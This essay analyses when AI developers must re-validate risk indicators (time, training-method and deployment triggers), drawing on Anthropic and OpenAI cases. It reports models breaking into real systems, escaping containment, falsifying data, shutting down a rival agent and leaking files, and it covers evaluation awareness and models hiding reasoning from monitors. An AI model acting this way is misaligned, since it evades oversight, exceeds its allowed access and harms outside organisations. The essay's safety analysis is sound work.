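Since version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, a Risk Report describes the company's models and activities as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and to stay applicable for several months. It expects this to be easier if staff don't have to add last-minute developments. Anthropic does not appear to have revised the policy since.

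Anthropic used the whole allowance the first time. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August came out on the 14th, 30 days after the coverage date of 15 July. The report met the six-month deadline, appearing 171 days after version 3.0 took effect. But it did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after the coverage date, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long.

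In both 2024 and 2026, Anthropic accepted older evidence in return for more thorough work. Whether that was worthwhile depends partly on how much can change in the meantime.

### How much change an interval hides

A measure of capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. A convenient measure is the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need.

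Estimates of the doubling time differ a good deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated it at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months.

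The table shows how far the horizon would grow at each rate. The seven-month row covers a six-month interval plus a 30-day lag before publication.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 2.8x | 4.1x |
| 7 months | 2.0x | 3.4x | 5.3x |
| 12 months | 3.3x | 8.0x | 17x |

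The range that Anthropic used for its old software checkpoint started at a horizon of two hours. If a model has a two-hour horizon now, a model six months later would have a horizon of 3.6 hours on the slowest trend and 8.3 hours on the fastest, which is above the top of the range. A developer that tests every six months could therefore find a model at the bottom of the range in one test and above the range in the next.

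The same arithmetic gives the safety buffer. Suppose a developer regards a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, as dangerous and checks every six months. To stay below 40 hours until the next check, the model must have a horizon under 22 hours at the current check on the slowest trend, and under 10 on the fastest. The measured score that should cause concern is therefore less than half as high on the fastest trend as on the slowest.

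A fixed interval therefore becomes laxer when progress speeds up. At the old rate, the horizon grows 1.8x in six months. To limit growth between checks to that amount, a developer would have to check every three and a half months if the horizon doubles every four months, and every 76 days if it doubles every 89 days. Anthropic lengthened its interval in October 2024, during the period for which METR later found the fastest rate. Anthropic could not have known this at the time, but a policy with a fixed interval ought to set a time for reviewing that interval.

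The 89-day figure is probably somewhat too short. In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. Nobody can therefore say with confidence which column applies to the newest models, and the indicator developers would use to set the interval is close to saturation. A model with a time horizon four times as long is also not necessarily four times as likely to enable a catastrophe.

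Average rates of progress can hide sudden jumps in capability. Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic had recently seen such a jump. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles, and according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the claims in the February report do not apply to Mythos Preview. The February conclusions on automated research therefore stopped applying to Anthropic's most capable model well before the next report was due. Anthropic relies on separate analyses of significantly more capable models to cover such jumps, and without them readers would have had to wait until August for updated conclusions.

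### Eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

A safeguard can also break and go unnoticed between scheduled checks. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that read conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) describes a long failure of these classifiers that the company disclosed in its August report.

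The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. During that time the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the least capable kind of attacker in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have found work with a vendor, for example in a red-teaming role, where the job is to provoke harmful answers.

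The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no flagged conversations. The number of flags is a risk indicator because it suggests how many people are trying to misuse the model. For contractor traffic it was zero, as it would have been if the classifiers had been working and nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

Re-measurement could not have exposed this fault, because counting the flags again would have given zero again. A simple re-validation, such as sending a request known to be harmful through the contractor platform and checking for a flag, would have shown immediately that the count was meaningless.

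Periodic review did not catch the gap in time. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report about nine months after the gap began, but *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that the team had left the contractor platforms out of its scope. The yearly re-approval of safeguards in version 2.2 of the policy would also have come too late. Safeguards introduced in May 2025 would have been due for re-approval in May 2026, after the gap had ended, and Anthropic had replaced the policy by then.

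It is unclear how Anthropic first noticed the fault. Staff may have found it while preparing the next report or during other work. The August report made the fault public four months after the gap had ended.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms in the affected period. Constantin reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* reports that people read the remaining 62 and found no case in which a model had given an attacker usable help. This result is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous biology. The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts.

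The finding also affects how far earlier assurances can be trusted. Constantin reports that Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Mowshowitz thinks the company's main worry is that it may have made similar mistakes elsewhere. He agrees, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic before anyone notices.

Would a shorter interval have helped? The contractors produced about 12 million exchanges a month. A check of every route to the model, repeated every six months, would have limited the unprotected traffic to about 73 million exchanges, and a quarterly one to about 36 million. But these figures assume that the check covers the faulty route. Suppose checks come every *τ* months, each finds an existing fault with probability *p*, and the fault starts at a random moment. On average the first check comes after *τ*/2, and every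 check that misses the fault adds another *τ*, so the average delay is

*τ* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

A thorough check every six months that finds 90% of faults has an average detection delay of 3.7 months, compared with 10.5 months for a hurried check every three months that finds 25%. If the checks exclude the contractor platforms, the chance of finding a fault there (*p*) is zero, however often the checks run. These numbers are invented, but they support Anthropic's 2024 argument that frequency is a poor substitute for thoroughness. That argument depends on the developer using the longer interval to look in more places.

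In another case, an event at a different company led Anthropic to a fault that its scheduled checks had not caught. In April 2026 a model under evaluation had internet access that it should not have had, and Anthropic did not notice for about three months. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began a large, unscheduled retrospective review and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked what period and which models the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

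### What a date can and cannot guarantee

Time-based triggers are useful largely because anyone can check whether a deadline was met. An outsider needs only two dates to check a six-month limit on publication, but would need to know about the developer's private algorithms to check a growth trigger. Deadlines therefore suit the kind of oversight that already exists. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers only procedure, so the reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without having to judge its reasoning.

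Dates are also easier to plan around than a growth trigger, because they don't depend on a forecast of the model's performance. For a full external review, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, which is much easier if they know when it will arrive.

A scheduled report can show what happened between reporting dates if the developer has to account for the whole interval and not just the day of publication. Anthropic's policy requires this to some extent. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report and reconsider decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind after reading the August edition, because it contained so many failures that Anthropic had not been obliged to disclose. However, such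 reports can include only failures that somebody has found.

Even if Anthropic meets its deadlines, a model released the day after a coverage date may not appear in a Risk Report for seven months. If Anthropic doesn't consider the model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it doesn't have to produce a separate analysis either. That is acceptable for a single minor release, but in seven months a company may make several and also change its tools and users.

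Anthropic has followed no timetable for re-validation, so publishing on time is also weak evidence of it. Between the February and August reports, the company revised its threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once, in May. The April change was a response to readers' comments, and the July change followed further discussion, with Anthropic admitting that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The company is right to reconsider its thresholds when someone finds a flaw, but when it can do so at any time, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change fixes a flaw or just suits the company. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should be much slower to change the rules while a release is pending.

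Setting a review date in advance would reduce suspicion that a developer had timed the review to suit a particular model. For example, a developer could announce in January that it would review its thresholds in June. It could still correct an urgent error before then if it explained why the correction could not wait. Version 3.4 sets a date for publishing reports but not for reviewing thresholds.

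## Triggers based on new training and elicitation methods

A developer can pass a scheduled check in June, change its training method in July, and have no reason to check the indicator again until December. A new-method trigger closes this gap by requiring a check when a developer trains or elicits a model in a way that the last full assessment did not cover, even if the pretrained model is unchanged.

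If a new training or elicitation method raises a model's capability and changes nothing else, the old score is too low but the test is still sound, so the developer only needs to re-measure. A method can also change how capability shows itself, for example if a model starts solving in one attempt what used to take it fifty. Or it can change how the model behaves under test, for example by making it more likely to notice that it is being tested. In either case, the developer no longer knows what the score means and has to re-validate the indicator.

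### How much capability post-training can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses the gains from techniques applied after pretraining as equivalent increases in training compute. This measure, the compute-equivalent gain, works like the factor *K* in effective compute but applies to a single technique.

They used published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it. Such a comparison usually gives only a lower bound on the gain from the technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in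 training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
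| Running the model as an agent that learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80x |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Anthropic once estimated that pretraining gains were 11.8x a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about eleven months. Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations gave a tenfold gain with 2.5% of the training compute. Many gains of this kind are narrow, as the InstructGPT row shows, whereas extra pretraining tends to help on all kinds of tasks. Davidson and colleagues don't have much confidence in any single figure, and the models they studied are now several generations old.

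There does not appear to be a newer estimate in units of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares pretrained models with the level that post-trained models built on the same compute can reach. The pretrained models were already close to that level on a test that mostly requires knowledge, but well below it on hard maths problems and on following instructions. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, a new post-training method would barely change the score on a biology quiz but could greatly change it on a long hacking task. In that case, a developer short of time should repeat the hacking task first.

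It is harder to predict which individual tasks will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined eighteen post-training runs released by different groups, eight on one small model and ten on another. On problems the models rarely solved, signals available before post-training, including how close the model already was to solving the problem, captured less than half of what was predictable. Other models already post-trained from the same base were a better guide. These were very small models doing mathematics, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model planning an attack. If it does, a developer can't use old scores to decide which tests to skip, and would learn more from a small trial run with the new method.

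### The same ability, shown differently

*Beyond Compression* (2026) compared three ways of post-training models for mathematics. Two used only distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers or guidance. The third added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. On easy problems, post-training mainly reduced the number of attempts a model needed to solve problems the base model could already solve. On hard ones, it also let the model solve problems the base model couldn't, and distillation alone could do this. The training methods differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

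The same rise in a model's score can add little danger in one domain and a lot in another, depending on how easily an attacker can retry. Suppose the model's chance of success in one attempt rises from 2% to 50%. An attacker who can try 100 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, already had an 87% chance of success and is now nearly certain to succeed. An attacker who gets only one try goes from a 2% chance to 50%. Someone probing a server can often retry with little effort, while someone growing a pathogen usually can't. Re-measuring the score would not reveal this difference.

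A method can also change how much of a model's reasoning people can see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how reliably these monitors detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and could do much more without writing any. The evidence for this decline comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In the company's alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

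This affects any indicator that depends on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI simulated 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Because the monitor judged the models partly by their reasoning, some of the fall could be due to Astra's reasoning revealing less. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. Subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, is much harder to recognise that way.

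It is also unclear which method was responsible. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The company is fairly confident that no significant reward acted directly on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase. A LessWrong post, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, doubts the claim about architecture and points to a new technique called recurrent depth, which normally means passing data through the same layers several times before producing each word. If OpenAI is right, the change may have come from more training of a familiar kind, and a rule that triggered re-validation only for new techniques would have missed it.

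### Behaviour under test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated had risen from 2% to 20.6% during a reinforcement-learning run. The pretrained model was the same at the start and the end, so a trigger based on growth in pretraining would not have fired. Any comparison of behaviour scores from before and after the run would have included this difference in evaluation awareness.

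Apollo later tested Astra, and OpenAI included the results in the system card. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Judged by re-measurement alone, this is a 200-fold improvement. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. That conclusion seems right, and it is a good example of re-validation because Apollo declined to rely on an excellent score even though the test had run properly.

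Evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and that it often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake, the result overstates the real danger. The institute was still running experiments to find out whether this was the case.

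In one inexpensive check, OpenAI removed the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check finds awareness by reading reasoning that had become less informative. OpenAI also gave a model pairs of task records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This kind of check is more robust to a change of method because it measures how realistic the evaluation is and does not depend on the evaluated model writing down its suspicions.

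### Four hard cases

A rule that requires re-validation whenever a developer adopts a new method works well if the method has a new name. It would have covered recurrent depth, for example, but other changes are harder to classify.

A rule triggered by new methods wouldn't fire if a developer ran the same reinforcement-learning method for ten times as many steps, yet evaluation awareness and control over reasoning both rose during such training. A rule based on total compute could miss the change too. If reinforcement learning made up 5% of all training compute and grew tenfold, the total would rise by only 45%. The developer needs a separate threshold for reinforcement learning, such as a check each time the number of steps grows fourfold from the last full assessment. The training team can read the number of steps from its logs, and an auditor with access to those logs could confirm it.

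A developer might keep the algorithm and the tasks the same but replace the people who grade the answers with another model. The rule would fire only if "method" includes the source of the reward, which it should, because the reward determines what training strengthens. If a grader gives better marks to reasoning that looks harmless, training can make the reasoning look harmless without changing what the model does. Perhaps only a few engineers would know that the grader had changed, and a large company may have many graders. Even the developer can't always be sure what the rewards acted on. OpenAI was only "fairly confident" that Astra's rewards had not acted directly on its reasoning.

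Each time a model is distilled from a new, stronger teacher, it can gain new abilities at a small fraction of the compute needed to develop them from scratch. It may also pick up undesirable behaviour. A trigger that looks only for new techniques would fire at most once for distillation, which is an old technique. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including generating data and grading. Such a record would show a change of teacher or grader as soon as it happened. It would not help if another company trained its model on answers collected through a public service. The teacher's developer might then see only unusual traffic, and outsiders would have to rely on the student's developer to disclose the distillation.

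The last case involves no training at all. Someone publishes a better scaffold, and an unchanged model can suddenly do more. A rule limited to training methods never fires here, even for a gain as large as the one Opus 4.6 got from an experimental scaffold. The developer may be among the last to know. Davidson and colleagues point out that far more people can afford such improvements than can afford to pretrain a frontier model. A developer therefore has to give someone the job of watching for new public techniques and trying them on models it has already released. (Giving a model new tools or access in a product is a change in deployment.)

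Defining "new" relative to the last full assessment works better than listing method names, which handles none of these cases well. The assessment should record the amount of reinforcement learning, the sources of reward, any teacher models, and the best scaffold the testers tried. Anything outside that record counts as new. The developer can then decide whether the trigger has fired by comparing two documents, and an outsider with access to both can check the decision.

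### What developers require

No major developer appears to have published a trigger based on new training or elicitation methods. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. These schedules depend on the model's stage, not on the methods used. Google comes closer by checking models that have finished a post-training run, but it does a full assessment only if it finds a material increase in capability, so a method that made the model better at recognising tests could go unnoticed.

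Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to making new methods a trigger for reassessment. A full assessment had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", where "widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group. A surprising advance would therefore have undermined the assessment's conclusion, but the policy did not require a new assessment when one occurred. It relied instead on the six-month rule for accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation, and on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer.

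OpenAI has changed its practice the most, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. In August it announced closer monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. This requirement is triggered by a model's capability, regardless of the method, so it depends on the developer estimating that capability correctly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

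In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI took the position that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI still treats that as an aspiration. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is harder to make for a training run because the model will change while the argument is in force.

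*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines, which cover training for alignment, containment and monitoring. A colleague writes a dissent report looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Developers should also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

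That last requirement, like the condition Google added in version 3.1 of its framework, comes close to a trigger for re-validation. But the safety case is mainly meant to show that the run itself is safe to conduct, and even a fully contained run can produce a model on which last year's tests are no longer valid.

It is also unclear how binding the position is. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) had described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new version does not appear to have come out by the start of December, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will contain a rule about new methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases, evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and requires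 a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The post describes current practice, which OpenAI can change more easily than a formal policy.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four independent evaluators access to internal resources, including unfinished models, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, another evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training, which is external re-validation. With this access, evaluators could notice a new reward source or a tenfold longer run, which they couldn't see by examining only the finished model.

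Under OpenAI's latest proposal for the whole industry, companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. That level would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's Pachocki accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. The other evaluations would therefore have to detect gains from the methods described in this section.

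### When methods change every week

Developers change their methods all the time, so a trigger that counts every change as new would fire constantly, and people would learn to ignore it. If only major changes count, a developer can avoid the trigger by describing each change as minor.

An example with invented numbers shows why a developer should neither skip re-validation nor try to do it after every change. Suppose the developer makes one change a week, and each has a 2% chance of making an indicator stale. After 26 weeks without a check, there is a 41% chance that at least one change has done so. But if re-validation takes a month, the developer can't do it every week. Now suppose the developer runs a quick screening test after each change and re-validates only when the test flags one. If the test catches 80% of the changes that make an indicator stale and wrongly flags 5% of the others,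 the developer would re-validate about twice in the 26 weeks, and the chance of an unnoticed stale indicator would fall to 10%.

The screening test should measure capability, how often the model shows evaluation awareness, and how well a monitor detects misbehaviour that the developer knows is present. The developer must compare each result with that of the last fully validated model, not the previous week's, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

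Large training runs start far less often than methods change, so a developer can also tie its reviews to them. It can write down its methods before a run and review any departure from them, much as OpenAI proposes. It can also try a new method on a small scale first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August, it used the time for smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. A small trial may miss effects that appear only after long training, so the developer would have to repeat the screening test during the full run.

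The objection is strongest for changes that the screening test can't detect. If a new method moves a model's reasoning out of the text, the measured rate of evaluation awareness may fall because the model no longer writes down its suspicions, and the screening result will then look better. A developer should therefore re-validate after any change to how the model reasons, or to whether its written reasoning affects its reward, whatever the screening test shows.

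## Triggers based on changes in deployment

Putting a model to a new use can make an old score misleading, even if the model's training and the testers' methods stay the same. A chatbot that answers questions and an agent that edits a company's code may run on the same weights (the numbers that training produces), but they could do very different kinds of harm. A deployment trigger therefore requires a check when the conditions of use change. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the model, which begins before any release and does not always lead to one.

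### Why an indicator is valid only for a use

A low score on a test of dangerous ability doesn't by itself show that a model is safe to use. The conclusion also needs four premises about the deployment:

1. Reach: in the test, the model had at least the tools, access and freedom that it will have in use.
2. Routes: the threat model includes the ways in which this use could lead to harm.
3. Exposure: the number of users and model runs, and the kind of users, stay within what the developer assumed when it set the threshold.
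4. Safeguards: the protections that the developer counts on are running and work in this use.

All four can become false even if the model's weights don't change. The score is then still a correct measurement, but the developer can no longer use it to conclude that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe. Repeating the test would only produce the same number.

For misuse, a simple calculation shows how little of the argument the score covers. Suppose people make *N* attempts a year to cause some harm with a model's help. Each would succeed with probability *p* if nothing blocked it, and safeguards block a share *b* of them. The expected number of successes is

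*N* × *p* × (1 − *b*)

The test provides evidence only about *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds if safeguards don't block it. If there are 100 attempts a year, *p* is 0.1%, and safeguards block 99% of attempts (all invented numbers), the developer should expect 0.001 successes a year, or one every thousand years. That rises to one every ten years if the safeguards aren't running in a new product, or if they work but the number of attempts grows a hundredfold. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal either change, because *p* stays the same. To keep the risk where it was, the developer would have to accept only a *p* one-hundredth as large and move its threshold on the test to match.

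Developers try to protect the reach premise by testing under permissive conditions. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They also match the test to the access that users will get, for example by fine-tuning the model first if OpenAI plans to release its weights. Evidence from permissive conditions also applies to stricter ones, so a developer that removes a tool from a model doesn't need a new check.

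This protection has limits. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and testing under generous conditions gives an upper limit only on ability. A model's behaviour doesn't consistently improve or worsen as it gets more freedom, so good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, even a more restricted one.

### Which changes break which premise

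New tools and internet access invalidate the reach premise, and often the routes premise too, since a model that can send data out of the company can also leak it. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. IT之家 reports that once a model enters internal use, staff can give it wider access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The isolation is sensible, but it means that evidence about the model's behaviour comes from a setting without the access it will later have.

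Conditions sometimes differ from what the testers assume even though nobody decided to change them. In the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and relied on an isolated environment, which did not contain the models. OpenAI concluded that it should not depend on isolation alone.

The break-ins that Anthropic found in its July review involved the same kind of mismatch. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The July review missed a set of affected runs, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August. A trigger that depends on someone reporting a change would have missed all four. The developer also needs to check routinely that the test environment is what the testers think it is.

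When many agents work together, harm can come from how they interact, which a test of a single agent can't detect. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from April 2026 in which OpenAI gave a group of agents a workbook to complete using only local files. The agents had trouble sharing files, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade-press article, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. The experiment used a controlled setting designed to bring out bad behaviour, so we can't infer from it how often this would happen in ordinary use. We couldn't learn that by repeating the old single-agent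 test either, so the developer needs a new test.

Large-scale internal use violates the exposure premise because it involves many more runs than testing does. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent test runs, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. That limit may be low enough for a pilot with a few hundred runs, but at a million runs a week, a rate just below 0.1% would mean almost 1,000 failures a week.

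Internal use also creates new ways for a model to cause harm, because a model that writes code and analyses results for its developer can affect the evidence about its own safety. Constantin reports that Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft of the August Risk Report, in which Mythos 5 was one of the main models assessed. The instance had access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and began its review by pointing out its conflict of interest. An extra reviewer is useful, but testing a model as a chatbot would provide little evidence about the risk of giving it this job.

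If customers can fine-tune a model, they may train away its refusals or teach it specialist knowledge, which invalidates the safeguards and reach premises. Each customer's version is also a new model that the developer may never have tested. Unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability, it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when it fine-tunes one of its own models that fell below its High threshold, the level at which strong safeguards become necessary. This policy is reasonable for small adaptations by the developer's own staff, but it is a poor guide to what a determined customer could do unless the original test included fine-tuning for the dangerous ability.

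Removing a safeguard makes a capability score less reassuring, even though the score is still accurate. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractor traffic. Its capability tests could all have been correct during that time, but the assumption that the classifiers covered every way of reaching the model was false. Changing a safeguard can have the same effect, for instance if a developer loosens a classifier because it blocks too many harmless requests.

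Releasing a model's weights permanently invalidates the reach, exposure and safeguards premises. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, attach any tools and run it without the safeguards on the developer's servers. The developer can't recall the model if a later check finds that the indicator was misleading, so it has to re-validate beforehand and leave a safety buffer for what people may learn to do with the model after release.

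### What the published rules cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a single-model analysis, which Anthropic calls an "off-cycle update", when the company releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model could pose much greater risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers changes in deployment more directly. The table shows how each document, read literally, would apply to a model that its developer has already assessed.

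| Change | Anthropic's off-cycle update | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or internet access | No | Yes, if the change is significant and the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Many agents working together | No | Yes, if the system substantially extends the frontier of capability |
| Large-scale internal use | Unclear, because the trigger compares models and not uses | Yes, for agents that substantially extend the frontier |
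| Fine-tuning access for customers | No | Yes, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Removed or altered safeguards | No, but the next Risk Report must cover noteworthy changes | Not listed, but evidence of a failing safeguard leads to a review |
| Release of weights | No | Yes, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply |

OpenAI's wording is the better of the two for this purpose. A changed deployment falls under its framework when it makes the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable", which is close to defining a stale indicator. The required follow-up is weaker. The model has to go through OpenAI's automated tests, which will produce the old scores again unless the testers adapt them to the new conditions. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, may then ask for a deeper investigation but doesn't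 have to. A new safeguards report would count as re-validation because it would list the ways harm could arise in the particular deployment, but OpenAI requires one mainly for models that have crossed a danger threshold.

Anthropic's triggers work better for new models than for new uses of existing ones, even though its misalignment threshold depends partly on use. The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model could cross it because staff gave the model more access, and readers might not learn of this until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. One partial exception is that when Anthropic decides which models a Risk Report must cover, it always counts an internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing significantly greater risk.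 The off-cycle rule uses nearly the same test but does not include this provision.

An off-cycle update can cover much more than new test scores. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April for Claude Mythos Preview, considers how people deploy and use the model, as well as evidence about its training and abilities. It concludes that the overall risk is very low but higher than for earlier models, and that Anthropic needs to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

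Both companies also review models before internal use. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes such a review in its chapter on misalignment. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. Risk Reports also look back at some decisions on internal use, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

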